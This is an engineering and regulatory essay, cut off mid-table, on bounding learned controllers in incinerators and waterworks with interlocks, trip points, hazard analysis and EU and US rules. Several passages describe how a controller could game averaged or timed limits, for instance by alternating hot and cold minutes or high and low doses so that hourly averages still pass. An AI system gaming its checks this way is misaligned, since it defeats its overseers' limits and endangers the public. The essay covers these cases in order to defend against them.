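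Operators must test the cut-off and its alarms at least weekly, or at least monthly if they document that weekly inspections would unduly restrict or upset operations. They must investigate any cut-off followed by an exceedance and record what they did about it. If ten exceedances occur within a 60-day block while waste is still in the chamber, operators must send the regulator a written report within five days.

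Under the rule, each failure to meet an operating requirement is a failure to ensure compliance with the emission standards, so those ten exceedances are not permitted. The blocks also have fixed boundaries, which leaves the same loophole as calendar-month averages.

The cut-off must still act during a malfunction, but exceeding a limit during one is not a violation if the operator had taken the preventive steps in its malfunction plan and follows the plan's corrective measures. Existing plants must submit these plans for approval by 30 November 2026, with a description of what could cause a malfunction. A plant with a learned controller should list the controller's failures among these causes. The exemption is unlikely to cover all of them, because US air rules define a malfunction as a sudden, infrequent failure that the operator could not reasonably have prevented, which excludes a controller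 fault that regularly cools the chamber.

### One temperature limit in numbers

Suppose a hypothetical incinerator meets the standards in three test runs with average chamber temperatures of 990, 1,000 and 1,010 °C. Its hourly rolling average must then stay at or above 1,000 °C. In normal service it runs at 1,050 °C. Because the test temperature becomes the limit, the operator has a reason to test at the lowest temperature that will pass.

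Now the chamber suddenly cools to 900 °C. Each minute at 900 °C lowers the hourly average by 2.5 °C, so the average reaches 1,000 °C after 20 minutes and the cut-off stops the feed in the 21st. By then the plant has burned waste for 20 minutes at 100 °C below its limit. If the chamber immediately returns to 1,050 °C, the average stays at 997.5 °C until the first cold minute drops out of the hourly average. The feed therefore remains off for about 40 minutes, which is expensive for the operator.

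A limit on the hourly average also lets a controller alternate 40 minutes at 1,050 °C with 20 minutes at 900 °C, since the average stays at exactly 1,000 °C and never triggers the cut-off. This releases more pollutants than a steady 1,000 °C, because the hot minutes already destroy nearly all of them and cannot make up for what escapes in the cold ones. A controller could find this pattern if it saved fuel by letting the chamber cool whenever wet waste arrived. The carbon monoxide limit would probably catch some of these episodes, since poor combustion usually produces more carbon monoxide, but the plant can address the problem directly by adding its own minimum for the one-minute average, for example 950 °C.

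Some limits depend on a calculation, so a faulty meter can loosen them. Under one of the mercury options for kilns, the operator must calculate what the mercury concentration in the stack gas would be if all the mercury in the waste escaped. The feed must stop when the 12-hour average of this figure exceeds 120 micrograms per cubic metre of dry gas. A kiln that feeds 1.2 grams of mercury an hour into 10,000 cubic metres of gas is at this limit. If the gas meter then reads double the true flow, the calculation allows 2.4 grams an hour. Under the eCFR rules, the operator may instead use two fixed limits, a maximum mercury feed and a minimum gas flow. With the same faulty meter, the fixed feed limit would still hold the feed to 1.2 grams an hour. The chlorine works uses a fixed lower bound on its residual for the same reason.

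### A learned controller beneath the cut-off

The US rule does not mention learned controllers, so engineers have to infer how it applies to them. A learned combustion controller would sit beneath the cut-off and write setpoints for air, support fuel and waste feed. The cut-off would read the instruments and close the feed valve regardless of those setpoints. The controller should have no write access to the calculation of averages or to the instrument ranges. Many of the operating limits apply only while waste is in the chamber, so the controller also should not be able to write the signal that shows whether waste is present.

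The cut-off provisions do not require hardware separate from the ordinary control system. An operator could apparently comply by programming the cut-off into the same computer as the learned controller, so compliance does not prove that the limit is independent of that controller.

An operator that installs or retrains a controller may also have to repeat the performance test. This applies if the work changes a practice documented in the operator's test plan or compliance notice and may adversely affect compliance with a standard that the operator does not monitor continuously. The operator must normally notify the regulator at least 60 days ahead and test again. Until it reports the results, it may burn hazardous waste only for testing, for up to 720 hours unless the regulator agrees otherwise. If the operator determines that the change will have no adverse effect, it only has to record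 the change and update its documents.

That distinction matters for a controller that retrains every week. The operator's best argument is that the operating limits hold whatever the new policy does, so emissions stay within what the test demonstrated. The alternating temperature pattern is a counterexample, because it meets the hourly limit under conditions the test never covered. The one-minute limit makes the argument much stronger.

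### The European incineration interlock

Article 50 of the EU's Industrial Emissions Directive (2010/75/EU) requires incinerators to keep the combustion gas at 850 °C or more for at least two seconds, or at 1,100 °C or more for hazardous waste with more than 1 per cent of halogenated organic substances, expressed as chlorine. An automatic system must block the waste feed during start-up until the plant reaches this temperature, and whenever the temperature later drops below it. The system must also block the feed when continuous measurements show that a disturbance or failure in the gas-cleaning equipment has pushed emissions over a limit. The EU amended the directive in 2024, so designers should work from the current consolidated text.

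A fixed legal temperature is easier to program than one derived from a test, but it may reflect the particular plant less closely. The incinerator in the example needed about 1,000 °C to demonstrate compliance in its test, 150 °C above the general European minimum. Article 50 gives no averaging period for the temperature, so the designer has to take one from the permit or agree one with the regulator. A long period would allow the same alternating pattern. A learned controller would again write setpoints subject to the interlock and have no access to the interlock itself.

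### The Machinery Regulation and self-evolving control

The incineration rules apply to any kind of controller, but the European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has specific requirements for control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230)*, a page by the compliance vendor The Art of Service.

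The regulation defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application and with a drive system other than human or animal effort. A motor-driven dosing pump, an air blower, a sludge centrifuge and the conveyor that feeds an incinerator would all normally meet this definition. A contact tank or chlorine analyser alone would not. Machines that work together under common control can also count as one machine, but it is less clear how much of a treatment works this could include. A water company that builds a dosing unit for its own use has the legal duties of its manufacturer.

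Annex III requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this ban expressly covers the learning phase. This is close to the requirement that a learned controller have no write access to its limits.

The wording may cover more than the limits, since every policy update arguably changes rules that the machine has generated. The manufacturer would then have to show that no update could lead to a hazardous situation, which nobody can do by inspecting a neural network. The manufacturer could instead rely on an external limit, because if the dosing unit cannot deliver a hazardous dose whatever setpoint it receives, no policy update can cause one. The regulation does not prescribe this design, but it is hard to see how else a manufacturer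 could let a controller learn in service and still show that its updates are safe.

Self-evolving control systems must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The term "movement space" suits a robot arm better than a pump, where the nearest equivalent is probably a permitted flow range. Where software performs a safety function, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to keep each record for a year. Logs of interventions and safety-software versions must cover five years after each upload.

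Fitting a learned controller to an existing machine may count as a substantial modification, which legally makes whoever fits it the manufacturer. One kind of substantial modification is a change that the original manufacturer did not foresee, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires a new protective device involving changes to the existing safety control system. A plant that has to rewrite its safety logic to contain a newly added learned controller could meet all of these conditions.

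Keeping the safety function outside the learned part has a legal benefit. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories of machinery that need third-party assessment. Two cover machine learning, but only where the self-evolving part ensures a safety function. If a fixed interlock limits the dose and the learned controller only chooses setpoints within that limit, the machine appears to fall outside both categories.

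The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's rules for products. In return, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, applying by 2 August 2028 (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers will in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two. This may not hold in a waterworks, because the exemption covers only AI that is high-risk as part of a product, and the AI Act has a separate category for water supply.

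### Safety components in water supply

Annex III, point 2, of the AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include sewage treatment or chemical plants. An incinerator that sells heat or electricity is harder to classify, because its combustion controller might also affect that supply.

The 2026 amendment redefined "safety component" to cover any component intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. The definition also covers any component whose failure or malfunction endangers them, whatever its purpose. Recital 7 of the amendment adds that a system does not fulfil a safety function if its provider intends it solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation.

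Recital 55 of the original Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. It gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

For systems in this category, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027. The provider must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, enable logging and human oversight, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. It assesses its own compliance, without an outside body. European Union rules allow a grace period for any type and model already on the market or in service by then, as long as its design does not change significantly. The recital on the grace period does not specify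 whether retraining counts as a significant change. New weights in the same network might not count, but giving the controller a new chemical to dose probably would.

### Does an outside limit keep the controller out of the high-risk class?

Suppose the chlorine works is in the EU, and its supplier argues that the learned controller is not a safety component because a separate PLC keeps the residual between 0.63 and 4.0 mg/L. The supplier says the controller's purpose is to save chemicals, which recital 7 treats as performance optimisation. The fixed PLC logic is not AI under the Act, because people wrote all its rules.

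The argument about purpose is reasonable but depends on what else the supplier has claimed. Under the Act, sales material and instructions help determine the intended purpose, so a brochure that promises safer water would weaken the argument. The recital excludes only systems intended solely for purposes like optimisation, and a controller that adjusts the dose to maintain disinfection has a purpose beyond saving chemicals.

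The part of the definition about failure is a bigger obstacle for the supplier, because it covers failure of the component and does not mention other protection. The supplier can argue that while the PLC limits work, no failure of the learned controller can push the residual out of range, so the failure alone endangers nobody. But if regulators always gave credit for other protection, a component could leave the high-risk class because someone had installed a good interlock around it. HSE counts control-system failure as a possible cause of a hazard, which fits the stricter reading that gives no such credit.

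The limits may also leave some dangers. A controller that held the residual just under 4.0 mg/L for months could produce excessive by-products if the source water changed. Frequent faults would make the PLC intervene more often, and each intervention relies on an analyser and a pump that can fail. If the safe response is to stop the supply, the controller's failure could leave a town without water.

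Recital 55 helps the supplier in one respect, because a dosing controller mainly runs the process and does not directly protect it. But a fallback controller lets the works run without the learned controller, so the supplier can no longer also argue for exclusion by saying that the works needs the learned controller to function.

An outside limit therefore strengthens the case that the controller is not high-risk, but does not settle it. The Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027, but they concern AI in regulated products and may not resolve the question for waterworks. A water company that relies on the supplier's argument should get it in writing, with an analysis of how each type of controller failure would affect the water, both when the limits work and when they fail. If the works used a learned model to estimate the chlorine residual for its interlock, the model's purpose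 would be to prevent harm, and the supplier would have little basis for claiming that it was not a safety component.

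## Using management standards and hazard analysis to decide which limits must be absolute

Whatever legal class the chlorine controller falls into, the plant's operators still have to decide which limits need an interlock. A treatment plant has hundreds of values that should stay within bounds, and it cannot stop the water for all of them. Management standards mostly help settle who is responsible for a limit. Engineers use hazard analysis to find out which limits matter most and how reliably they must be enforced.

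### From a legal duty to a named owner

ISO 14001 is the main international standard for environmental management systems, the procedures an organisation uses to control its effects on the environment. ISO launched the current edition on 15 April 2026, replacing the 2015 edition (ISO, 2026). The certification company DNV expects the deadline for moving old certificates to the new edition to be May 2029 (*New edition of ISO 14001 published*), so for now a plant may hold a valid certificate to either.

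The standard requires an organisation to list its compliance obligations, set operating criteria for the activities that affect them, and evaluate whether it complies. It contains no concentrations or temperatures. For the sewage works with the ammonia permit, one entry might look like this:

- **Obligation:** monthly average ammonia of at most 3.1 mg/L.
- **Operating criterion:** a long-term average of 2.45 mg/L while the learned controller keeps the variation low, and 2.0 mg/L under the fallback controller.
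- **Owner:** the process manager, who must sign any change to either target.
- **Record:** each day's ammonia, the target in force and the version of the policy that was running. The manager compares the month's official samples with the permit.

Without the policy version, nobody could later check whether a bad month followed a retraining.

Two changes in the 2026 edition matter for learned controllers. ISO describes a more formal approach to managing change, in clause 6.3, and a wider duty of oversight that covers "externally provided processes, products and services". Both seem to apply when a supplier updates a controller's policy remotely, although neither is specific to retraining. The plant should therefore list policy updates among the changes it reviews.

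A certificate is still weak evidence that the limits are right. Auditors check that the organisation has criteria, follows them and acts on the results, but they do not normally recalculate a CT value.

### Critical control points and water safety plans

The food industry uses hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) to decide where control is essential. The World Health Organization (WHO) adapted this method for drinking water. *Water Safety Plans* (2022), a copy of a chapter from WHO's drinking-water guidelines, names HACCP and the use of multiple barriers as the main models for a water safety plan. Such a plan covers the supply from catchment to tap, and WHO's *Water safety plan manual* (2023) gives suppliers step-by-step guidance on it.

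A HACCP team first describes the water and its intended use, draws a flow diagram of the plant and confirms that the diagram is correct. The WA Department of Health's *Guidelines for the Non potable Uses of Recycled Water in WA* lists the seven steps that follow: analyse the hazards, choose the critical control points, set critical limits, monitor them, establish corrective actions, verify that the plan works, and keep records. If the plant has a learned controller, the diagram should show data flows as well as pipes, because the controller can connect two parts of the plant that no pipe joins.

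The section *3.3.2 critical control points* in the National Health and Medical Research Council's Australian drinking-water guidelines defines a critical control point as a step that staff can control and that is essential for keeping a hazard at an acceptable level. Staff must be able to measure the step's performance against a limit often enough to catch a failure in time, and they must have a correction ready.

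Chlorination meets these conditions, but the learned controller that chooses the dose does not, because no single measurement separates a sound policy from an unsound one. The critical limit should therefore be set on the chlorine in the water.

At the chlorine works, the hazard is that *Giardia* and other pathogens survive treatment. The control point is chlorination in the contact tank, measured at the outlet, and the critical limit is the 0.63 mg/L derived from the CT bound. The works adds a target and an alert level of its own:

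| Level | Chlorine residual at the outlet | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.0 mg/L | The learned controller adjusts the dose setpoint |
| Alert | 0.85 mg/L | The operator checks the pump and analyser, hands dosing to the fallback controller and prepares to stop the flow |
| Critical limit | 0.63 mg/L | An interlock, with its trip point between 0.63 and 0.85 mg/L, stops or diverts the water |

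The learned controller can be useful in the range between the target and the critical limit. According to NHMRC's *9.4.3 critical limits at critical control points*, a plant would not generally have to report a missed target to the health authority if the correction works. But under NHMRC's *10.2.1 Short-term evaluation of operational monitoring*, a breached critical limit means the plant has lost control of the process, and staff should notify the authority immediately.

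People outside the plant also have a say in critical limits. NSW Health, the health department of New South Wales, requires a utility to consult the local public health unit before changing one. A supplier's software update should therefore never be able to change a critical limit.

HACCP allows many kinds of corrective action. NHMRC's *A1.8 Chlorination as an example of a critical control point* lists actions ranging from recalculating CT to immediate automatic shutdown. It also warns that even short periods of poor chlorination can seriously endanger health, and this is a reason for making the response at the critical limit automatic.

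### Plants that divert or stop the water automatically

In California, a plant that turns treated sewage directly into drinking water must automatically keep the water out of the public supply if it misses any minimum for pathogen reduction or exceeds its limits for nitrate, nitrite or organic carbon. The California Code of Regulations' *Pathogen and Chemical Control Point Monitoring and Response*, in force since October 2024, sets the minimums at 16-log for viruses, 10-log for the parasite *Giardia* and 11-log for the parasite *Cryptosporidium*. Each log is a tenfold reduction.

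Each treatment process receives a number of logs of credit only while it meets its critical limits. Suppose a plant has 18 logs of virus credit, six of them from ultraviolet lamps. If the lamps miss a critical limit, the total drops to 12 and the control system must divert the water or shut off the flow. A plant with 22 logs could lose the same six and keep running with 16.

Two of the rule's requirements would improve almost any limit on a learned controller. First, if for any reason, such as a failed analyser, online monitoring cannot show that a process is meeting its limit, the plant must treat the limit as missed. Second, water must take long enough to travel from the measurement point to the diversion valve for the plant to measure, calculate and close the valve. If those steps take five minutes in total, the first tenth of the water must take at least five minutes to reach the valve.

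The Kooragang water recycling plant near Newcastle, Australia, supplies industry. It was adding a coal terminal as a customer, and because the terminal would use some of the water for firefighting, 6.5 logs of virus removal were required. Kooragang Water's *KIWS Recycled Water Management Plan* (2022) reaches exactly 6.5 by claiming credits of 0.5 for the sewage works upstream, 0.5 for microfiltration, 1.5 for reverse osmosis and 4 for chlorination. This leaves no margin, so losing any of these credits would put the water below standard.

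The upstream credit depends on the turbidity of the incoming water. If turbidity exceeds 10 NTU for more than 60 minutes, the control system closes a valve to the terminal, but an existing customer with a lower requirement continues to receive water. Supply to the terminal resumes only after good water has flushed the bad water past the terminal's connection.

The plan's figures also appear to contain a mistake. Kooragang Water defines alert criteria as stricter than critical limits, but the alert level is 15 NTU for more than 30 minutes, so water at 12 NTU would reach the critical limit after an hour without triggering the alert. If the critical limit's timer restarts whenever turbidity dips below 10 NTU, a controller could also keep the water above 10 NTU for 59 minutes of every hour without reaching the limit.

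The credit for reverse osmosis depends partly on a weekly calcium test, which is too infrequent for an interlock, so the interlock must rely on continuous conductivity readings between tests.

A small plant designed for Australia's Davis Station in Antarctica avoids most of these timing problems by treating water in batches. According to the *Interim Operating Manual* (2022), one chlorine contact tank fills while a second holds its water for the required time. To claim 4-log virus inactivation, the batch must reach a CT above 22 mg·min/L with pH below 8.5, turbidity below 2 NTU and temperature above 10 °C. If the batch or any earlier treatment stage breaches a critical limit, the control system returns the water to the start before anyone drinks it, and the station can use stored water in the meantime.

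The chlorine works has a continuous flow and one tank, so its engineers cannot copy this. They need to know how the controller might cause a breach and how often the interlock would have to act.

### The learned controller as a cause of deviation

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured meeting of people who design, run and maintain a plant. The team divides the plant into sections and states what each should do. It then combines quantities such as flow or dose with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to identify possible deviations. For every deviation that makes sense, the team records possible causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any action needed.

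With an ordinary controller, the team can usually trace a deviation to a failed part or a known line of logic. The team can't list the causes of a learned policy's deviations this way, so it should assume that the controller can output any value it has permission to write. For the chlorine works, four causes need to be considered separately. The figures below assume full flow and water that normally consumes 0.3 mg/L of chlorine, so a dose of 1.3 mg/L leaves the target residual of 1.0 mg/L.

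A learned controller might wrongly set the chlorine dose to 0.6 mg/L because today's water resembles water in its training data that needed little chlorine. The outlet residual would then fall to 0.3 mg/L and the CT to 9, below the required 19. A floor on the dose setpoint would catch this error early.

If the controller's software hangs, its output can freeze, for example at a setpoint of 1.3 mg/L. After a storm, organic matter in the river may then raise chlorine consumption to 0.8 mg/L, which leaves 0.5 mg/L at the outlet and a CT of 15. The minimum dose limit doesn't trigger, because 1.3 mg/L is a normal dose. Checking for an unchanging setpoint is also unreliable, because a working controller may hold a steady dose all night. Instead, the controller can increase a counter at every step, and the PLC can switch to the fallback when the counter stops. But the counter shows only that the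 program is running, so the works still needs the limit on the residual.

If the controller alternates the chlorine dose between 0.5 and 2.1 mg/L every five minutes, the average dose is still 1.3 mg/L. If the tank mixes the water well, the outlet analyser may read close to 1.0 mg/L throughout, even though some of the water may have spent much of its time in the tank with only 0.2 mg/L of chlorine. A limit on how fast the setpoint can change would prevent this.

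A faulty sensor can cause the controller to underdose. Suppose the outlet analyser starts to read 0.5 mg/L too high, so a true residual of 1.0 mg/L reads as 1.5. The controller cuts the dose until the reading returns to 1.0, as it was trained to do, and the true residual falls to 0.5 mg/L. An alarm or interlock that uses the same analyser also receives a reading of 1.0, so it does not trigger.

The last case is the most serious of the four, because one fault both causes the underdosing and disables the protection. This could also happen with a conventional feedback loop, but a learned controller may use a dozen instruments, and a fault in a temperature probe that nobody considers important could change the dose in ways the team cannot predict.

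HAZOP teams often set aside combinations of two unrelated failures as too unlikely, but they should not do this for two setpoints written by the same policy. If the controller sets both chlorine and pH, a single bad decision could lower the chlorine and raise the pH, and at pH 7.5 the water needs 0.76 mg/L of chlorine instead of 0.63.

### Calculating how reliable the interlock must be

HAZOP shows that the works needs an interlock on low chlorine, but not how reliable the interlock has to be. Engineers often work that out with layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate how often something starts a dangerous sequence, multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails, and compare the result with the highest frequency the organisation will tolerate.

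For the chlorine works, assume that:

- underdosing begins once a year, from all causes together
- an alarm with an operator's response fails one time in ten
- the company will tolerate badly disinfected water reaching the town 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years.

The interlock's probability of failure on demand, p, must then satisfy:

1 × 0.1 × p ≤ 0.001

so p can be at most 0.01. The interlock may fail no more than one time in a hundred.

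A failure probability of 0.01 is the border between safety integrity level (SIL) 1, which covers 0.1 down to 0.01, and SIL 2, which covers 0.01 down to 0.001. An interlock that barely meets 0.01 leaves no room for error elsewhere in the calculation. If underdosing actually begins twice a year, the failure probability has to be 0.005, which is well inside SIL 2. A careful designer would therefore specify SIL 2 from the start.

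An interlock in the plant's normal PLC is not good enough here. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, allows an ordinary control system to claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk. With p at 0.1, the town would get badly disinfected water once in a hundred years instead of once in a thousand. Seqwater, the bulk water supplier for south-east Queensland, notes in its *I-SPE-STD-005 Process Control Standard* (2026), though, that most of its control loops have no SIL rating. It gives ammonia storage, fluoride dosing and dam gates as examples of where to consider one.

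The answer depends heavily on the starting frequency of once a year. If a supplier claims the lowest rate that HSE accepts for any control system, one dangerous failure in about eleven years, and ignores every other cause of underdosing, the permitted p becomes 0.11 and the interlock apparently needs no SIL rating.

Such a claim needs far more evidence than a new controller can have. If failures occur at random, an operator needs about three years without one to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no more than once a year. Showing a rate of no more than once in eleven years takes about 34 years without a failure, at one plant or in total across several comparable plants. A controller that retrains every month may never run one policy long enough to build up such a record.

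In line with HSE's rule for control systems, the calculation gives the learned controller no credit as a layer of protection, because it starts the sequence in most of the HAZOP cases. It also gets no credit when something else goes wrong, such as a partly blocked dosing line. A good policy may well detect the falling residual and raise the dose, but it would be using the same pump and analyser as the rest of the control system, and the policy that handled the blockage in last year's test may no longer be in service.

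**The alarm.** The operator's response earns its factor of ten only under certain conditions, and a learned controller can undermine several of them. The alarm loses its credit if:

- it depends on the analyser whose error caused the underdosing, or shares an analyser with the interlock
- the controller can change the alarm's settings, or the operator's correction has to pass through the controller
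- nobody is on duty, or so many alarms are sounding that the operator is likely to miss this one
- the operator has too little time to act.

At the chlorine works, the tank upstream of the analyser is already full of underdosed water by the time the outlet residual falls. At full flow, 90% of newly corrected water takes more than 30 minutes to reach the outlet, so raising the dose is too slow and the operator has to stop or divert the flow. If the procedure only calls for raising the dose, the hazard analysis should give the alarm no credit. A second analyser just after the dosing point would give an earlier warning.

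If the alarm loses its credit, the calculation becomes 1 × p ≤ 0.001. The interlock may then fail only once in a thousand demands, which is the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3 and very hard for a small works to achieve. Sharing equipment between the alarm and the interlock can be worse than losing the alarm credit. If both relied on one analyser that failed to show low chlorine on 0.5 per cent of occasions, that fault alone would let underdosed water through 0.005 times a year, five times the tolerable frequency, however good the rest of the interlock was.

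### Absolute, waivable and advisory limits

A limit should be absolute if the hazard analysis shows that a single breach could harm people before anybody had time to intervene, and if there is no good reason to operate beyond it. If staff occasionally have a good reason to exceed a limit, it should bind the learned controller at all times, but a named person should be able to suspend it for a fixed period. All other limits can be advisory, meaning that a breach raises an alarm or goes into a report.

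| Limit at the chlorine works | Class | Who may suspend it |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet residual of at least 0.63 mg/L | Absolute | Nobody, while water flows to customers |
| Outlet residual of at most 4.0 mg/L | Absolute with a timed waiver | The operations supervisor, during a contamination incident |
| Floor, ceiling and rate limit on the dose setpoint | Absolute with a timed waiver | The operations supervisor, when the source water changes suddenly |
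| Alert at 0.85 mg/L, target of 1.0 mg/L, chemical use | Advisory | Not applicable |

The upper limit can be waived because US rules let a waterworks raise chlorine above the usual maximum for as long as it needs to deal with specific contamination, for instance after a main breaks. The learned controller should never decide to waive the limit.

Seqwater similarly separates hardwired interlocks, which work in every operating mode, from logic-based ones. Every logic-based interlock must allow overrides, but only an operations supervisor or someone more senior may make them, and only with a formal change record. Under those rules, a limit that nobody may waive would have to be hardwired.

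Calibration needs a separate waiver. Seqwater lets staff hold an analyser's reading at a fixed value while they calibrate it, and the alarms and interlocks act on that value. For instruments with a critical-control-point alarm, the default limit is 30 minutes, after which the real reading returns automatically. Operators cannot raise the maximum, but they can restart the timer before it runs out, so a plant should also cap the total hold time.

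A held reading is particularly risky with a learned controller, which would keep choosing doses based on a number that no longer responds to them. The chlorine works should switch to its fallback controller before any waiver begins. Because the lower limit has no waiver, the works must either have a second analyser to take readings during calibration or stop the flow.

The main objection to absolute limits is that they cause needless shutdowns. If a plant has twenty such limits and each trips falsely once in five years, false trips stop the plant four times a year. Stopping a waterworks carries risks. Low pressure can draw dirty groundwater into leaking pipes, fire crews may find the hydrants dry, and restarting disturbs the treatment. After enough false trips, staff also start looking for ways to bypass the interlocks.

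This is a good argument for having few absolute limits, and engineers should review them as the plant changes. Kooragang's engineers downgraded a control point on dechlorination in 2018, and in 2022 they reinstated one on incoming water because the new customer needed it. Seqwater weighs the cost of lost production when deciding whether to install an interlock, and tracks how often each one activates.

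It is a weaker argument against making a particular limit absolute, because the automatic response need not be a shutdown. If the learned controller breaks the rate limit on its setpoint, the PLC can switch to the fallback and keep the water flowing. Kooragang, for example, cuts off one customer while still serving another. If trips are frequent because the controller saves chlorine by running close to the limit, the works should raise the controller's target and leave the limit unchanged.

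Based on the figures, the low-chlorine interlock is worth keeping even if it has to stop the flow. If it trips falsely once in five years, removing it would prevent two needless stoppages a decade. But the alarm would then be the only protection, and the works could expect to send poorly disinfected water to the town once in that decade.

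## Building the limit into the plant: trip points, interlocks and independence

The low-chlorine interlock has to trip while the residual is still above the 0.63 mg/L bound. The margin above the bound has to be large enough to keep badly disinfected water from getting out, but not so large that the works keeps stopping for no reason.

### Setting the trip point

The engineers start from the bound and add one allowance for analyser error and another for the fall in chlorine while the interlock responds:

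trip point = bound + analyser error + (fastest fall × response time)

trip point = 0.63 + 0.05 + (0.02 × 7) = 0.82 mg/L

The sample takes one of the seven minutes to reach the analyser, the analyser takes two to settle, the logic takes one to confirm the reading, and the outlet valve takes three to close without causing a pressure surge.

The sampling delay is often the easiest to shorten. For feedback control, *Design Standard DS 78 Chemical Dosing* (2023), from Western Australia's main water utility, Water Corporation, sets a target of less than three minutes from a change in dose to a reading of its effect, and accepts up to five where three is impractical. It recommends putting the sensor in the main, pumping samples at high speed and choosing continuous analysers over those that treat each sample with reagents. It also reserves a separate analyser for each critical sample point, because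 a shared analyser reads its points in turn.

The fall of 0.02 mg/L a minute represents a complete loss of dosing at full flow. Five well-mixed compartments in a row model the contact tank reasonably well, because their baffling factor of 0.49 is close to the works' 0.5. If the outlet residual is 1.0 mg/L when dosing stops, the fastest fall in this model is about 0.016 mg/L a minute, which the engineers round up to 0.02.

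That figure depends on the residual the learned controller was holding beforehand. If it had been holding 1.5 mg/L, the residual would be falling by about 0.024 mg/L a minute at the trip point and could be down to 0.60 mg/L by the time the valve had closed. The engineers therefore have to cap the residual the controller may hold, raise the trip point, or add a second trip that acts when a meter on the hypochlorite line shows no flow.

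Process safety time is the interval between a failure and the hazardous event it would cause if no protection acted. In the same model, the outlet falls to 0.82 mg/L about 36 minutes after dosing stops and to 0.63 mg/L after about 48 minutes, so the process safety time is about 48 minutes. An interlock on the outlet can use only the last 12 minutes. If its analyser reads 0.05 mg/L too high, that falls to about nine minutes, and the interlock needs seven.

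The alert at 0.85 mg/L is only 0.03 mg/L above the trip point. At the fastest assumed fall, the operator has 90 seconds to respond, which is too short to justify the factor of ten assigned to the alarm in the reliability calculation. An analyser just after the dosing point would detect the same failure about half an hour before the trip, so the alarm used in the calculation should be based on that analyser. The outlet alert is still useful for slow changes. If the residual falls by 0.1 mg/L an hour, the alert comes 18 minutes before the trip.

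A works with room for more pipe can put more distance between the sampling point and the shut-off valve, as California requires for direct reuse, instead of adding a margin to the trip point. If the water took seven minutes to travel that distance, the 0.14 mg/L margin would be unnecessary and the trip point could be 0.68 mg/L. At full flow, this would require 58 cubic metres of pipe volume, or about 200 metres of 600-millimetre main.

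The upper trip point follows in the same way, with the allowances subtracted from 4.0 mg/L.

### Deciding which readings to trust

Suppose each chlorine analyser misses a real fall two times in a hundred and causes a false trip once in five years. The interlock as a whole may fail at most once in a hundred demands, so one analyser is not enough. With two or three, the engineers have to choose how many must agree before the interlock acts:

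| Analysers that must read low | Chance of missing a real fall, if faults are independent | Same, if a tenth of faults affect every analyser | False trips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.2 |
| Either of two | 0.0004 | 0.0023 | About 0.4 |
| Both of two | 0.040 | 0.038 | Very few |
| Any two of three | 0.0012 | 0.0030 | Very few |

Two-out-of-three voting, which HSE gives as an example of fault tolerance, is the only arrangement here that performs well on both counts. It is equivalent to acting on the middle reading. As the third column shows, a fourth or fifth analyser of the same kind would add little, because most of the remaining risk, 0.002 out of 0.003, comes from faults that affect all the analysers together.

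The interlock also depends on its actuators, which HSE warns are frequently the least reliable part of a trip. If the outlet valve sticks two times in a hundred, the valve alone exceeds the allowance for the whole interlock. The works can design the interlock to cut power to the pumps that supply the town as well as close the valve. If these two actions share no fault, the probability that both fail is 0.0004. Adding 0.003 for the analysers and 0.0005 for the logic gives about 0.004, well inside SIL 2.

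Voting works only if the logic can detect invalid readings, and missing readings are the easiest to detect. Many instruments send their reading as an electric current, from 4 milliamps for zero to 20 for the top of the range. A broken wire carries no current, so the logic can distinguish a broken wire from a reading of zero chlorine.

Frozen readings are harder to catch. A working analyser's signal usually flickers, so the logic can reject one that stays exactly constant for, say, ten minutes. But if the sample line blocks, the analyser may keep correctly measuring the same trapped water. The chlorine in that water decays, so the reading drifts down. This eventually trips the low limit, which is safe, but the high limit would not trip if the plant overdosed. A flow switch on the sample line detects the blockage directly.

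Two physical limits can be used to check for implausible readings. The chlorine residual in the tank can't fall by 0.5 mg/L in a minute, so a sudden drop of that size points to the instrument. The outlet residual also can't exceed every dose of the past few hours, provided the incoming water contains no chlorine. This second check would catch the most serious case from the hazard study, in which an analyser reading 0.5 mg/L too high led the controller to cut the dose to 0.8 mg/L. Once the water that had received higher doses left the tank, the analyser's reading of 1.0 mg/L would be impossible. The check needs reliable records of dose and flow, and it misses smaller errors that the water's own chlorine consumption can hide.

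If the logic finds an invalid reading, it can raise an alarm, trip, or remove the analyser from the vote. HSE allows for all three. Removing one analyser from a two-out-of-three vote leaves two that must agree, and the table shows that this would miss a real fall about four times in a hundred. Counting the invalid analyser as a vote to trip is safer, because either of the others can then stop the water, but it makes false trips more likely until somebody repairs the analyser. If two analysers are invalid, the interlock should act.

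The fault signal must also reach the learned controller. If the PLC replaces a missing reading with zero, the controller will probably raise the dose to correct a shortage that doesn't exist. The PLC should hand dosing to the fallback controller whenever an input the learned controller uses is invalid.

### Where to enforce the limit

The outlet interlock is the last barrier. Engineers can also limit the dose at several earlier points, most of which are cheaper and act sooner:

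| Enforcement point | What it stops | What defeats it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump size and day-tank volume | Feeding more than a fixed rate, or a fixed amount a day | Low water flow, stronger solution, a siphon | Little, but leaves less reserve for dirty water |
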